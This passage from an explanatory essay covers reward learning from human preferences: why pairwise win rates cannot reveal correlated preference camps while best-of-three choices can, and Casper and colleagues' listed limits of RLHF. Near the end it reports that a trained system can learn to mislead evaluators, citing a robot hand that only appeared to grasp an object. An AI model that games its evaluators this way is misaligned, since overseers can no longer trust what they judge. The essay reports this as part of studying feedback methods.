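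Even exact win rates may not be enough to identify the camps. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) studied correlated preferences, where someone who values one option highly is also likely to value certain others highly. They assume that people's rewards for the options follow a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities. They prove that, with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average rewards and correlations give the same win rate for every pair, so more pairwise votes can't reveal which combination is right.

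Asking people to pick the best of three does reveal it. In the next example, patients A and B would each gain many years of life, and C has waited longest. Twelve people vote on each pair, then on all three.

| Group of twelve | A against B | A against C | B against C | Best of three (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected preferences | 6–6 | 6–6 | 6–6 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Half favour years of life, half waiting time | 6–6 | 6–6 | 6–6 | 3, 3, 6 |

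In the second group, the people who favour years of life split their votes between A and B, while the others all pick C. The pairwise votes are the same in both groups, so the Bradley-Terry rule fits them perfectly with three equal scores, which do not reflect the camps at all.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices uniquely determine the averages and correlations of the rewards, except for the zero point and unit of the reward scale, which choices can't determine. They assume that the rewards are normally distributed, that no option's reward can be calculated exactly from the others once the zero point is fixed, and that the learner knows the exact choice frequencies. They also give an efficient way to estimate the averages and correlations from limited data, and report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets.

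The impossibility result applies to pooled win rates, not to every use of pairs. If each person compares A with C and B with C, and the learner keeps each person's two answers together, the data can show whether people who prefer A to C also tend to prefer B to C. A stated reason might provide this information from a single comparison. Someone who prefers A to C "because of the extra years" will probably also prefer B to C. Neither proof covers reasons, and the kidney studies did not test whether reasons predict choices in this way.

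### When the judge is wrong

The disagreement between camps is one of several general problems that Casper, Davies and colleagues described in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They thought better methods could solve some of these problems but considered others fundamental. For example, a single reward function can't represent a diverse society, and even one person's values are hard to capture in one. Richer feedback also takes more effort to give, people can't reliably judge difficult work, and a system can learn to mislead them.

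Later work has eased some of these limits. Best-of-three choices and separate models for each person preserve disagreement that pooled pairwise comparisons lose. Torne and colleagues found in 2026 that richer feedback, in their case on separate criteria, isn't always slower. Neither advance helps when people misunderstand what they are judging.

Asking for a reason may make such a mistake worse. In OpenAI's 2017 work, a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. Someone fooled by it would choose that video and sincerely explain that the robot had grasped the object. If the learner treats the choice and the reason as independent, each right 80% of the time, its confidence rises from 50% to 94%. But both come from the same mistaken observation, so the reason adds no evidence, and the confidence should rise only to the 80% that the choice alone would justify.

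Better information about the options would help more than another question about the choice. A display of contact force, like the one in the 2024 labelling tool by Lyu and colleagues, could have shown the evaluators that the robot's hand wasn't touching the object.
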